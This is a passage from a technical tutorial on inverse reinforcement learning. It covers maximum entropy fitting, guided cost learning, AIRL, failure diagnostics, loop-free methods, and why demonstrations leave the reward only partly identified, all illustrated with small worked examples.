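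The walker's policy can have one adjustable number per route, a logit, with each route's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. The formula then simplifies to $\partial J/\partial z_i = \pi_i (R_i - J)$, where $z_i$ is the logit of route $i$. Under the maximum entropy weights (−2.08, −4.16), A and C each return −8.32 and B returns −6.24. A uniform policy averages −7.62, so the gradient is 0.46 for B and −0.23 for the other two. After one step of size 1, B's logit is 0.69 above the others, which makes B twice as likely as either and raises its probability from 1/3 to 1/2.

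A second step takes it to 0.69, and with enough steps the policy always takes B. Adding an entropy bonus of weight 1 replaces $R_i$ in the gradient with $R_i - \log \pi_i$, and $J$ with the average of that quantity, so a route loses some of its advantage as it becomes more likely. The first step is the same, but the second reaches only 0.63. The policy settles where $R_i - \log \pi_i$ is equal for all routes, at probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which match the walker's frequencies.

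Which version to use depends on what the policy is for. If the fitted reward is right, always taking B earns 0.42 more per trip than the walker's mixture, so someone who only wants a good route is better off without the bonus. Someone simulating pedestrians to test a self-driving car needs some simulated walkers to take A and C, so the training has to use the same bonus that the fitting assumed. With a weight of 0.5, the simulated walker would take B 97% of the time, and with a weight of 2, only 59%. Dividing all rewards by 2 has the same effect as doubling the weight, so rescaling the rewards can change how varied the behaviour is. Even with the right weight, the policy reproduces only how often the walker takes each route. If the real walker takes C only after rain, and rain isn't part of the state, the simulated one will take C on dry days too.

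### Why fitting and training alternate

The reward gradient is the demonstrated feature averages minus the averages that the current reward would produce. With three routes, the learner can calculate the second set of averages with a short sum. In a large problem, it has to train a policy on the current reward and run it to estimate them. When the reward changes, both the policy and the comparison based on it are out of date.

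If the learner skips the retraining and keeps comparing the walker with its first, uniform policy, the gradient stays at (0, −0.23). After 100 steps of size 1, the mud weight is −23 and the length weight is still 0. A policy trained on that reward with the entropy bonus avoids A and divides its trips evenly between B and C.

So the two steps alternate:

```
start with reward parameters θ and a policy π
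repeat:
    K times:
        run π and score its trajectories with the current reward
        move π along the policy gradient, entropy bonus included
    run π and record its trajectories
    g = average gradient of the return over the demonstrations
        - average gradient of the return over π's trajectories
    θ = θ + step size × g
until the two averages agree
return θ and π
```

When K, the number of policy updates per reward update, is large, the policy trains almost to convergence on each reward, as in the full inner loop. With K = 1, the policy improves slightly before each small change to the reward, and neither converges before the other. This takes less compute, but it relies on each round starting from the previous round's policy.

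The loop can also be read as a game between two players. A reward player chooses $\theta$ to make the demonstrator score as far above the learner as possible, and a policy player changes $\pi$ to close the gap:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[R_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_\theta] - H(\pi).$$

In the walker example, the reward player first penalizes mud and then length. The game ends at the maximum entropy solution, where no choice of weights gives the demonstrator a higher expected reward than the learner. At each move, the reward player only needs to find a reward that scores the demonstrator above the current learner.

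### Guided cost learning

For a robot, the obstacle is $Z(\theta)$, the sum of exponentiated returns over all possible trajectories. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated it by importance sampling. The learner draws $M$ trajectories from some distribution $q$ and corrects for the fact that $q$ favours some of them:

$$Z(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp R_\theta(\zeta_j)}{q(\zeta_j)}.$$

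The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that can produce every trajectory, but a poor $q$ makes it useless in practice. If a sampler takes route C 98% of the time, a batch of 20 trips will usually contain only route C, and the estimate will then be about a tenth of the true value. A sampler that takes the routes in proportions 1, 8 and 1 gives the exact value from a single trip, because the ratio in the formula is the same for every route. The ideal sampler is therefore the soft-optimal policy for the current reward, which the loop is already training.

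Finn and colleagues therefore used the policy's practice runs for both purposes. Each round, the robot ran its current policy a few times and added the trajectories to a pool. The learner updated a neural network cost (a reward with the sign reversed) using the whole pool, then improved the policy, limiting how much it could change in one round. The pool also had to include the demonstrations, because otherwise the network could raise their returns without limit while the estimate of $Z$, computed from other trajectories, hardly changed.

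Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, after guiding its arm through each task 25 to 30 times. One task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. The robot had cracked a plate when using a cost function that the researchers designed by hand. Guided cost learning succeeded every time, while an earlier method with a fixed sampling distribution never did. In a harder task, pouring almonds into a cup, the policy trained alongside the cost succeeded in 84.7% of attempts at new cup positions, but a new policy trained on the finished cost succeeded in only 34%. The researchers concluded that the costs explained the demonstrations only locally, and suggested keeping the policy and discarding the cost on such tasks.

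### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a reward worth keeping. Their method, usually shortened to AIRL, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Here the discriminator sees a state and an action and estimates the probability $D$ that they came from the demonstrator:

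$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp u(s,a)}{\exp u(s,a) + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The discriminator has to learn only the score $u$, because the learner's own $\pi(a \mid s)$ is already available. The policy then trains on the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which equals $u(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$. This is the score plus the entropy bonus, so training the policy to make the discriminator misclassify its actions also trains it to be soft-optimal for $u$. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, $D$ is 1/2 everywhere and $u = \log \pi$. For the walker, $u$ is then −0.22 for B and −2.30 for A and C, so B leads by 2.08, as before. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a closely related method, has an unrestricted discriminator, so it yields a policy but no usable reward.

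The discriminator also does some of the feature selection, so nobody has to decide beforehand to compare length and mud. Rawat and Rust cite a 2023 result that, with a logistic discriminator and enough data, this kind of training amounts to matching simulated averages to real ones, and that it automatically selects and weights the most informative averages.

In tasks with several steps, though, $u$ converges to the advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures how much better an action is than usual in that state. The advantage depends on the dynamics. In a maze where the way to the goal runs left around a wall, it favours going left, and it still does after someone moves the wall and blocks that path. Fu and colleagues split the score to remove this dependence:

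$$u(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The $h$ terms are potential-based shaping, a change to the reward that leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. They can encode which way to go, leaving $g$ to encode which states are good in themselves.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists the conditions for $g$ to equal the true reward up to a constant. The true reward and $g$ must both depend only on the state, actions must have deterministic outcomes, training must reach the exact solution of the game, and the states must be sufficiently connected. Few practical problems meet all these conditions, so it is better to treat the split as a useful bias than as a guarantee.

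In the main transfer experiment, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a simulated four-legged "ant" running forward, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on that reward. The altered ant turned to face forward and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. A policy copied over from GAIL scored −58.8 and didn't move forward, while training on the true reward gave 315.5. AIRL closed about half the gap between those two scores. Restricting the reward to states lowers the score when nothing changes between training and use. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted one 1,840, slightly above the demonstrator's 1,811. All the demonstrations came from trained policies, not people.

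### Signs that the loop is failing

The walker example oscillates if the learner has no entropy bonus, always takes the best route under the current weights (the shortest if there is a tie), and starts with both weights at zero. The learner first takes A. Since A is shorter than the walker's average, the update makes the length weight positive, and the learner switches to C. The next update returns the length weight to zero and leaves the mud weight at −0.8. The learner then takes B for eight rounds, and the mud weight rises by 0.1 each round until both weights are back at zero and the cycle repeats. Over the ten rounds, the learner takes the routes in exactly the walker's proportions, but no single round's policy matches them, and the weights never come near (−2.08, −4.16). With the entropy bonus and a fully trained policy each round, the same updates converge. *A Lecture Note on Offline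 RL and IRL, Part II* warns that in larger problems, alternating updates can also collapse onto a few behaviours or settle at a poor solution. Plotting the learner's feature averages for each round shows a cycle that wouldn't be visible in the final numbers.

A discriminator can also become too accurate. If it recognises the demonstrator perfectly, perhaps from a detail irrelevant to the task, it scores everything the learner does about equally badly, and the policy gets no signal about what to improve. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices. Restraining the discriminator made little difference on the four easiest locomotion tasks. It helped on harder ones, where ordinary techniques such as dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training) worked nearly as well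 as those designed for adversarial training. Without restraints inside the network, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

Discriminators needed to be smaller and more strongly regularized for human demonstrations than for synthetic ones. The AIRL reward was best on synthetic data, but the GAIL reward, $-\log(1-D)$, did better on human data. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the AIRL reward penalizes the learner too heavily for visiting states the person never visited, which the learner may be unable to avoid. They had human data for only two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated hand, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, the difference is a good reason not to tune a method on synthetic demonstrations alone.

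The opposite problem is a discriminator that lags behind the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one discriminator update per policy update leaves the reward noisy and exploitable. To fix this, the paper updates the discriminator several times per round on a store of old and new samples, and caps extreme rewards. Discriminator accuracy near 50% can therefore mean either that the learner has matched the demonstrator or that the discriminator has learned nothing.

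For anyone who wants the reward itself, the most important failure doesn't show up during training. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave several methods four demonstrations of a point moving to a goal in the plane. They measured how far from the goal each method's trained policy ended up, then discarded that policy and trained a new one from scratch on the finished reward.

| Method | Policy trained with the reward | New policy, same starts | New policy, new starts |
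|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The entries are squared distances, so smaller is better. Guided cost learning looked perfect until a new policy was trained from scratch on its reward. AIRL's reward was high along the demonstrated paths and flat elsewhere, which gave a new policy little guidance from an unfamiliar start. With three times as much training, the AIRL policy got to within 0.08, so the reward's peak was in roughly the right place. The two-player reading explains this pattern, because late in training the learner stays close to the demonstrations, so errors in the reward elsewhere in the plane go uncorrected.

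Szot and colleagues' method, BC-IRL, learns a reward that is good at training a policy to imitate the demonstrator. It takes a policy gradient step on the current reward, checks how closely the updated policy's actions match the demonstrator's, and differentiates through that step to find a reward that would have trained the policy better. In a reaching task with goals spread well beyond the demonstrated ones, new policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for AIRL's reward. Reusing the policy AIRL had already trained gave 38%, so AIRL's reward had no advantage over its policy in that test.

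Testing a fitted reward requires training a policy on it, even if the reward correlates with a known true reward. *IR³* (2026), which recovers rewards from language models, points out that two rewards can agree on average and still differ where they most influence training. It therefore trains a new policy on the fitted reward from the original starting model, and reports that this recovers 96–99% of the improvement.

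### Setting the demonstrator's gradient to zero

The loop exists because the learner needs to know what behaviour each candidate reward would produce. Pirotta and Restelli (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Policy Gradient Minimization*, avoided that question. If the demonstrator's policy is already optimal for some reward, no small change to it raises the return, so its policy gradient under that reward must be zero. The learner can look for the reward that makes this true:

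1. Fit a policy with adjustable parameters to the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. For each feature, estimate how its average would change with each policy parameter.
3. Find the weights for which these changes cancel, or come as close to cancelling as possible.

With weighted features, step 3 is a small algebra problem. Setting every weight to zero always solves it, so Pirotta and Restelli required the weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1.

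The walker is not an optimal demonstrator. With the demonstrated frequencies as the policy, the gradient over the logits of A, B and C is (−0.1, 0, 0.1) for average length and (0.09, −0.08, −0.01) for average mud. Only the mud gradient has a nonzero entry for B, so the two gradients cancel only if both weights are zero. If length and mud are costs whose weights sum to 1, weights of 0.45 and 0.55 give the smallest gradient, which makes mud count as much as 1.2 units of length instead of 2. If the gradient of the entropy bonus, (0.17, −0.33, 0.17), is added, the total can be set to zero exactly, with weights of (−2.08, −4.16). These are the maximum entropy weights, found without any loop. The choice between assuming optimal and soft-optimal behaviour therefore matters as much here as it did in training.

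On simulated control problems with a known policy, Pirotta and Restelli recovered good approximations of the weights from few trajectories, provided they used a baseline. On the simplest problem, 1,000 trajectories without a baseline gave a larger error than 10 with one. On the standard mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, their method outperformed its competitors when data were very scarce and ranked in the middle with more data. The estimates become unreliable when the features' gradients point in similar directions, and the solution may not be unique when the reward has more weights than the policy has parameters. Any error in the cloned policy also carries over into the reward.

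A demonstrator who is still learning violates the zero-gradient condition, but the changes in their policy give information about their reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that such a demonstrator moves their policy along the gradient of their own reward. Given a series of the demonstrator's policies, the method looks for the reward weights whose gradients best explain the change from each policy to the next. It can be used with learning demonstrators, whom Bayesian fitting with a fixed policy has to exclude, but only if they improve by roughly following this gradient.

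### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still build on AIRL, as in *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026), which identifies unstable training as the framework's weakness. More often, researchers now use guided cost learning and AIRL as baselines for methods that stabilize the loop or remove it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* lists four main families: adversarial methods, methods that match how often the learner visits each state and action, maximum likelihood methods, and IQ-Learn, which learns a Q-function and derives the reward from it. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* that IQ-Learn's rewards may transfer less well because a Q-function mixes the reward with the dynamics.

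Their own algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), keeps the loop but limits how far the reward can move in each round. They prove that, with a small enough limit and a fully trained policy in every round, the demonstrations never become less probable from one round to the next. The practical version doesn't exactly meet either condition, because it only partly trains the policy and adjusts the limit as it runs. It still did well with one demonstration per task. On a simulated ant, PIRO scored 5,967, the demonstrator 5,926 and AIRL 991. On a humanoid, the scores were 5,955, 5,501 and 281, in the same order. AIRL's low scores are partly due to the scarce data, since Fu and colleagues had given it 50 demonstrations. PIRO scored lower than GAIL on a one-legged hopper, and on a pen-turning task with ten demonstrations it scored only 254, against the demonstrator's 1,063.

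Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove the loop. They first clone the demonstrator with a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action through repeated small corrections. These corrections point toward actions more typical of the demonstrator. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the Q-function also rises in that direction. The learner can therefore reconstruct how Q varies between actions, compute the soft value $V$, and calculate the reward as $Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s')$.

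The corrections contain no information about how Q varies between states, so the method sets Q to zero where the task ends and otherwise favors small rewards. This choice is an assumption, since the unknown part amounts to a potential shaping. It seems to have worked well on the six tasks tested, where the recovered rewards had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true ones, against 0.66 for AIRL and 0.69 for a maximum likelihood method. Fitting was usually two to three times as fast as with the fastest competitor. Performance fell with fewer demonstrations, because the method learns the shape of Q only from actions near those the demonstrator took. Acting on the reward still requires training a policy on it, but only once.

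## Why demonstrations do not determine the reward

A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. A reward of 1 for the demonstrated action in each state and 0 for every other action fits too, though it only restates the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give examples of both kinds. More data would not rule out either reward, because both fit even when the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy.

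A soft-optimal demonstrator reveals more about the reward than an exactly optimal one. If the reward were zero everywhere, it would choose its actions as randomly as possible, so a consistent preference for some actions rules out the zero reward, though many other rewards still fit the demonstrations.

### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

A two-step task shows the ambiguity that remains. In state $s$ the demonstrator can take action $a$, which has reward 0 and leads to $x$, or action $b$, which has reward 1 and leads to $y$. From $x$ or $y$, the only move ends the task with reward 0. Rewards are not discounted. An optimal demonstrator always takes $b$, and a soft-optimal one with $\sigma = 1$ takes it 73% of the time.

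Doubling every reward does not change what the optimal demonstrator does. The soft-optimal demonstrator would then take $b$ 88% of the time, so a learner can infer the scale of the reward from its choices, but only if the learner already knows $\sigma$.

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change either demonstrator's behaviour, because every trajectory has two steps and so gains 20. Adding a constant can change behaviour when the demonstrator can make the task longer or shorter. For example, a taxi driver who received a bonus for every road segment would take detours.

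Potential shaping allows much more freedom. Pick any function $\Phi$ of the state, with value zero where the task ends, and set

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each potential along a trajectory enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state:

$$\sum_t \gamma^t R'(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_0).$$

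The demonstrator can't change where it starts, so its ranking of policies stays the same. With a potential of 5 at $x$ and 0 elsewhere, the two-step task looks like this:

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Taking $a$ | 0 | 5 |
| Taking $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| Leaving $x$ | 0 | −5 |
| Leaving $y$ | 0 | 0 |
| Return through $a$ | 0 | 0 |
| Return through $b$ | 1 | 1 |

If the reward depends on a random outcome, only its average affects behaviour. In the drawbridge example, the shortcut's reward is equally likely to be −2 (bridge down) or −14 (bridge up), and a flat −8 would lead to the same choices. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) use the term redistribution for changes to the reward that preserve this average.

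The demonstrations also don't determine the reward in states the demonstrator never visits. If no sequence of actions leads to a state, its reward can be anything. If an optimal demonstrator could reach the state but doesn't, Skalse and colleagues show that its reward can take almost any value that doesn't make the visit worthwhile. For example, a district that an optimal taxi driver avoids may contain any mixture of good and bad streets, provided that the penalty for entering is greater than anything the driver could gain inside.

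### What each kind of policy determines

For a soft-optimal demonstrator, Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits. Choose any function $v$ of the state. Then

$$r(s,a) = \sigma\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

is the only reward for which $\pi$ is soft-optimal and $v$ is the value function. The policy determines the first term and leaves $v$ completely open. In the two-step task, $v(x) = 0$ gives the original reward and $v(x) = -5$ gives the shaped one. The cause is that a Q-value adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows, and behaviour depends only on the sum.

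Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, so one number per state remains unknown. Two rewards on states and actions share a soft-optimal policy exactly when they differ by a potential shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, the economists Magnac and Thesmar showed this for their version of the model in 2002.

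An optimal demonstrator leaves a larger set. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, write it, for a task with a fixed number of steps $h = 1, \dots, H$, as

$$r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) - \sum_{s'} p_h(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s') - A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}[a \text{ is never taken in } s].$$

Here $V$ is any value function and $A$ is any penalty of zero or more on the actions that the demonstrator avoids. The original reward in the two-step task has a penalty of 1 on $a$, but 0.01 or 100 would fit equally well. Setting $V$ and $A$ to zero gives the zero reward. If the learner knows that the demonstrator takes each optimal action at least some of the time, every penalty must be strictly positive. This rules out the zero reward unless the demonstrator takes every action.

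| What the learner knows exactly | What remains open |
|---|---|
| The Q-function | Redistribution among outcomes |
| A soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational policy, with its noise level | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| An optimal policy | Redistribution, shaping and the size of each penalty |
| Trajectories from an optimal policy | All of these, and most of the reward in unvisited states |

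Maximum entropy fitting nevertheless found a single pair of weights for the walker, because the reward had to be a weighted sum of length and mud. A reward of that form cannot include shaping terms, which the demonstrations alone could not have ruled out.

Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity in the reward tolerable if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the ambiguity is tolerable for training an optimal policy in the demonstrator's own environment, because neither shaping nor redistribution changes which policies are optimal there.

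### What happens when the dynamics change

Suppose someone reroutes action $a$ so that it also leads to $y$. The original reward still gives 0 for $a$ and 1 for $b$. The shaped reward still gives 5 for $a$, but the learner no longer passes through $x$, so it never receives the −5. An optimal policy for the shaped reward always takes $a$, and a soft-optimal one takes it 98% of the time, whereas the demonstrator would take it 27% of the time. The two rewards fitted the original behaviour equally well, and no further demonstrations from the original task could have distinguished them.

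This is consistent with the fact that shaping preserves optimal behaviour in every environment, which holds if the shaping term is recalculated for each actual next state, so that a move from $s$ to $y$ includes the potential of $y$. A learner that has stored "5 for action $a$ in state $s$" can't recalculate it. A learner that stores a reward for each whole transition has no data on the reward for this one, because it has never seen $a$ lead to $y$.

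Redistribution causes a similar failure. If repairs keep the drawbridge down 90% of the time, the shortcut's true average rises to −3.2, which beats the main road's −4. A learner that recorded a flat −8 for the shortcut stays on the main road. Skalse and colleagues prove that this error can be arbitrarily large. Wherever the transition probabilities change, for any chosen average there is a reward that fits the old environment perfectly and has that average in the new one. For example, a reward of 2 with the bridge down and −18 with it up averages −8 before the repairs and 0 after them. The proof needs rewards that depend on the next state. Restricting rewards to states and actions rules out redistribution but still allows a potential of 5 at $x$.

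Fu and colleagues went further and restricted the reward to states alone. This removes the shaping ambiguity under the conditions given earlier, but only if the true reward doesn't depend on actions. The true reward in the two-step task does depend on them. The state-only rewards that fit the demonstrations make $y$ worth 1 more than $x$, and after the rerouting they rate $a$ and $b$ as equally good, although the demonstrator still prefers $b$.

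### Estimating the whole set

Since the data can't single out one reward, theorists instead estimate the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell's inequalities already describe this set. Estimating it separates the error in the estimated set, which shrinks with more data, from the error due to the size of the true set, which depends on the environment and the demonstrator. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits Metelli and colleagues with the first analysis of how many samples the estimate requires. It also describes work from 2024 on fixed data sets, which may not cover enough of the environment to determine the feasible set. That work estimates the largest learnable set inside the feasible set and the smallest learnable set that contains it.

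Measuring the error requires a distance between rewards. Zhao and colleagues compare the values that two rewards assign to the states a policy visits:

$$d^\pi(r,r') = \max_h \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big|V_h^\pi(s_h;r) - V_h^\pi(s_h;r')\big|.$$

If we ignore the limit on the size of rewards, the distance between the original and shaped rewards in the two-step task is 5 for a policy that always takes $a$, because $x$ has value 0 under the original reward and −5 under the shaped one. So a large distance doesn't imply different behaviour. The measure is for comparing an estimated reward with its exact counterpart.

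A common way to extend such a measure to sets is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. Zhao and colleagues use a stricter comparison. They put the same $V$ and $A$ into the true and estimated formulas and take the largest difference between the results over all choices of $V$ and $A$. They also show that an earlier measure by Lindner and colleagues can be 0 for two problems whose rewards are a distance of 1 apart, because it doesn't properly account for errors in the estimated dynamics.

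Their algorithm for recorded data estimates the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's actions by counting, then plugs these estimates into the formula. It subtracts a penalty, larger where there are fewer data, so that with high probability no estimated reward exceeds its true counterpart. Without the penalty, a planner would tend to choose actions whose rewards happened to be overestimated. With it, a policy that is nearly optimal for the estimated reward is also nearly optimal for the true counterpart, provided the two rewards are close along some near-optimal policy.

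The table gives the number of episodes for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ over the whole set, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and terms that matter only for larger $\varepsilon$. $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is now the number of actions, and $H$ is the number of steps. $C$ grows when the recorded data rarely cover what the evaluation policy does.

| Setting | Enough for every problem | Necessary for some problems |
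|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | $H^4S^2C/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^2SC\min(S,A)/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The learner explores and sees the demonstrator's choices | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^3SA\min(S,A)/\varepsilon^2$ |

Halving the error takes four times as many episodes in either setting. The upper bound for recorded data resembles the one for ordinary reinforcement learning from recorded data, apart from an extra factor of $S$ that comes from estimating all the rewards at once. On this basis, Zhao and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as "no harder than standard RL" in this setting.

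That answer covers only the number of episodes needed to estimate the set of rewards consistent with the demonstrations. Even with unlimited data, the learner would recover a set that includes the zero reward. The upper and lower bounds also agree, up to powers of $H$ and logarithms, only when there are at least as many actions as states. In a road network, the states are hundreds of thousands of segments and the actions are a few turns at each, so the bounds are far apart. The paper's guarantees for transferring rewards to a new environment hold only when that environment is sufficiently similar to the old one.

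Estimating the reward takes much less data when it is a weighted sum of features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in the soft-optimal version the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrated trajectories. Quadrupling the number of trajectories therefore halves the error. They scale each direction of error by how strongly it affects the fit, so an error that behaviour can't reveal does not count.

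### Information that narrows the set

Watching the same person under different dynamics addresses the problem most directly. In the rerouted task both actions lead to $y$, so the choice depends only on their immediate rewards. If the demonstrator still takes $b$ 73% of the time, the reward for $b$ must be 1 higher than the reward for $a$. Behaviour in the original task then implies that the reward for leaving $x$ equals the reward for leaving $y$, and the shaped reward no longer fits.

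More generally, Cao and colleagues prove that the behavior of two soft-optimal demonstrators with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors determines that reward up to a constant, if their environments differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains this condition through reward shaping. Identification fails if shaping the true reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same altered reward.

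Small differences between environments are enough for the theorem but help little in practice. If the rerouting sends $a$ to $y$ only 1% of the time, a demonstrator with the original reward takes $a$ 26.9% of the time and one with the shaped reward 27.9%. A learner would need about 8,000 observed choices for that gap to reach two standard errors. Some environments are also more useful than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grid worlds with the same features and different layouts. Teaching in one of them recovers a reward that works in both, while teaching in the other fails to rule out rewards that fail in the first. If all routes across the walker's field were equally muddy, no number of trips would reveal a dislike of mud. A learner that can choose the dynamics a person faces could look for informative layouts.

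This remedy assumes that the person's reward stays the same and that they know about the change. A driver who hasn't heard that a bridge is closed will still head for it. A wrong model of the person adds further ambiguity.

A deadline can help identify the reward, as a second environment can. With one step left, a demonstrator in $s$ compares only immediate rewards, so it would take $a$ 98% of the time under the shaped reward and 27% under the original. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour up to a deadline determines the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the learner knows the final payoff, and the available actions lead through a sufficiently varied mix of states. If the reward may change from step to step, it is ambiguous again. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from that case and narrows the set of possible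 rewards by preferring sparse or low-rank ones.

Economists usually add a known reward instead. Suppose the learner knows that one action in each state, $a_0$, pays zero. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* then recovers the rest in three steps, with $\sigma = 1$:

1. Differences between Q-values come from the observed probabilities: $Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_0) = \log\pi(a \mid s) - \log\pi(a_0 \mid s)$.
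2. The values solve $V(s) = \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a_0)V(s') - \log\pi(a_0 \mid s)$, which has exactly one solution and doesn't contain the unknown reward.
3. These give every Q-value, and the reward is $r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)V(s')$.

In Rust's bus study, the action with the known payoff is replacing the engine. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general condition, that the average reward of some policy is known in each state. In the simplest case, that average is zero.

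The lecture note calls the assumption of zero reward a normalisation, because it doesn't restrict the behaviour that the model can represent. The assumption is harmless for predictions in the same environment, but reliable predictions in a new environment require the true rewards to be zero. Suppose the shaped reward in the two-step task were the real one, and a learner assumed zero reward for $a$, leaving $x$ and leaving $y$. The learner would recover the original reward and predict $b$ after the rerouting, although the demonstrator would mostly take $a$.

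Several imperfect demonstrators can also narrow the set. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require a stated limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best. The learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Suppose one walker always takes route B and is optimal, which gives $\theta_M \le \theta_L \le 0$. A second walker always takes route A and falls short by at most 0.5, which adds $\theta_M \ge \theta_L - 0.5$. A unit of mud therefore lowers the reward by at most 0.5 more than a unit of length does. Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, and that good coverage can make up for the absence of any near-optimal demonstrator. The method requires that the demonstrators share a reward and that the limits are correct. It also requires a rule for choosing among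 the remaining rewards, because the zero reward satisfies every limit.

Subgoal labels are easier to collect. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a person gives one or two full demonstrations and marks the states that any successful attempt must pass through, such as the turning point when parking a car. The learner tries each stretch between marked states, and the person demonstrates again only where it fails. On path-planning tasks, the method needed a fraction of the demonstrations that ordinary fitting did. The person must be able to name the critical states. The experiments show that the labels save data, but the paper does not prove that they remove the shaping ambiguity.

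Judgements about short pieces of behaviour can remove this ambiguity. If a person directly compares leaving $x$ with leaving $y$, a penalty of 5 affects their answer immediately. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible transition, provided the person's errors follow a Boltzmann model with a known noise level. The frequency of errors reveals the size of each difference in reward. Comparing complete trajectories from the start state doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the potentials cancel again.

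### Planning for the worst remaining reward

Sometimes no further information is available and the learner must act anyway. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to the usual practice of picking an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treating it as true. They choose the option $x$ whose worst loss over the set is smallest:

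$$\min_x \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} L(r,x).$$

The loss $L$ depends on how the recovered reward will be used. For planning in a new environment, it is the return of the best policy for $r$ minus the return of the chosen policy, both measured under $r$.

In the rerouted task, suppose the learner considers every potential at $x$ between −5 and 5. The reward for $a$ could then be anything from −5 to 5, while the reward for $b$ is 1. Compared with the best action, always taking $b$ could lose up to 4, and always taking $a$ could lose up to 6. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss takes $a$ 40% of the time and loses at most 2.4. If the original reward is correct, this policy loses 0.4, while always taking $b$ loses nothing.

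Lazzati and Metelli call the guaranteed bound, here 2.4, the uninformativeness of the data for the task. A large value is a reason to collect other data before deploying anything. The bound depends heavily on which rewards the learner allows, and doubling the range of potentials would more than double it. A Bayesian learner with a symmetric prior over the potentials would average them to zero and always take $b$, which is the right choice here only because the prior happened to be centred on the truth.

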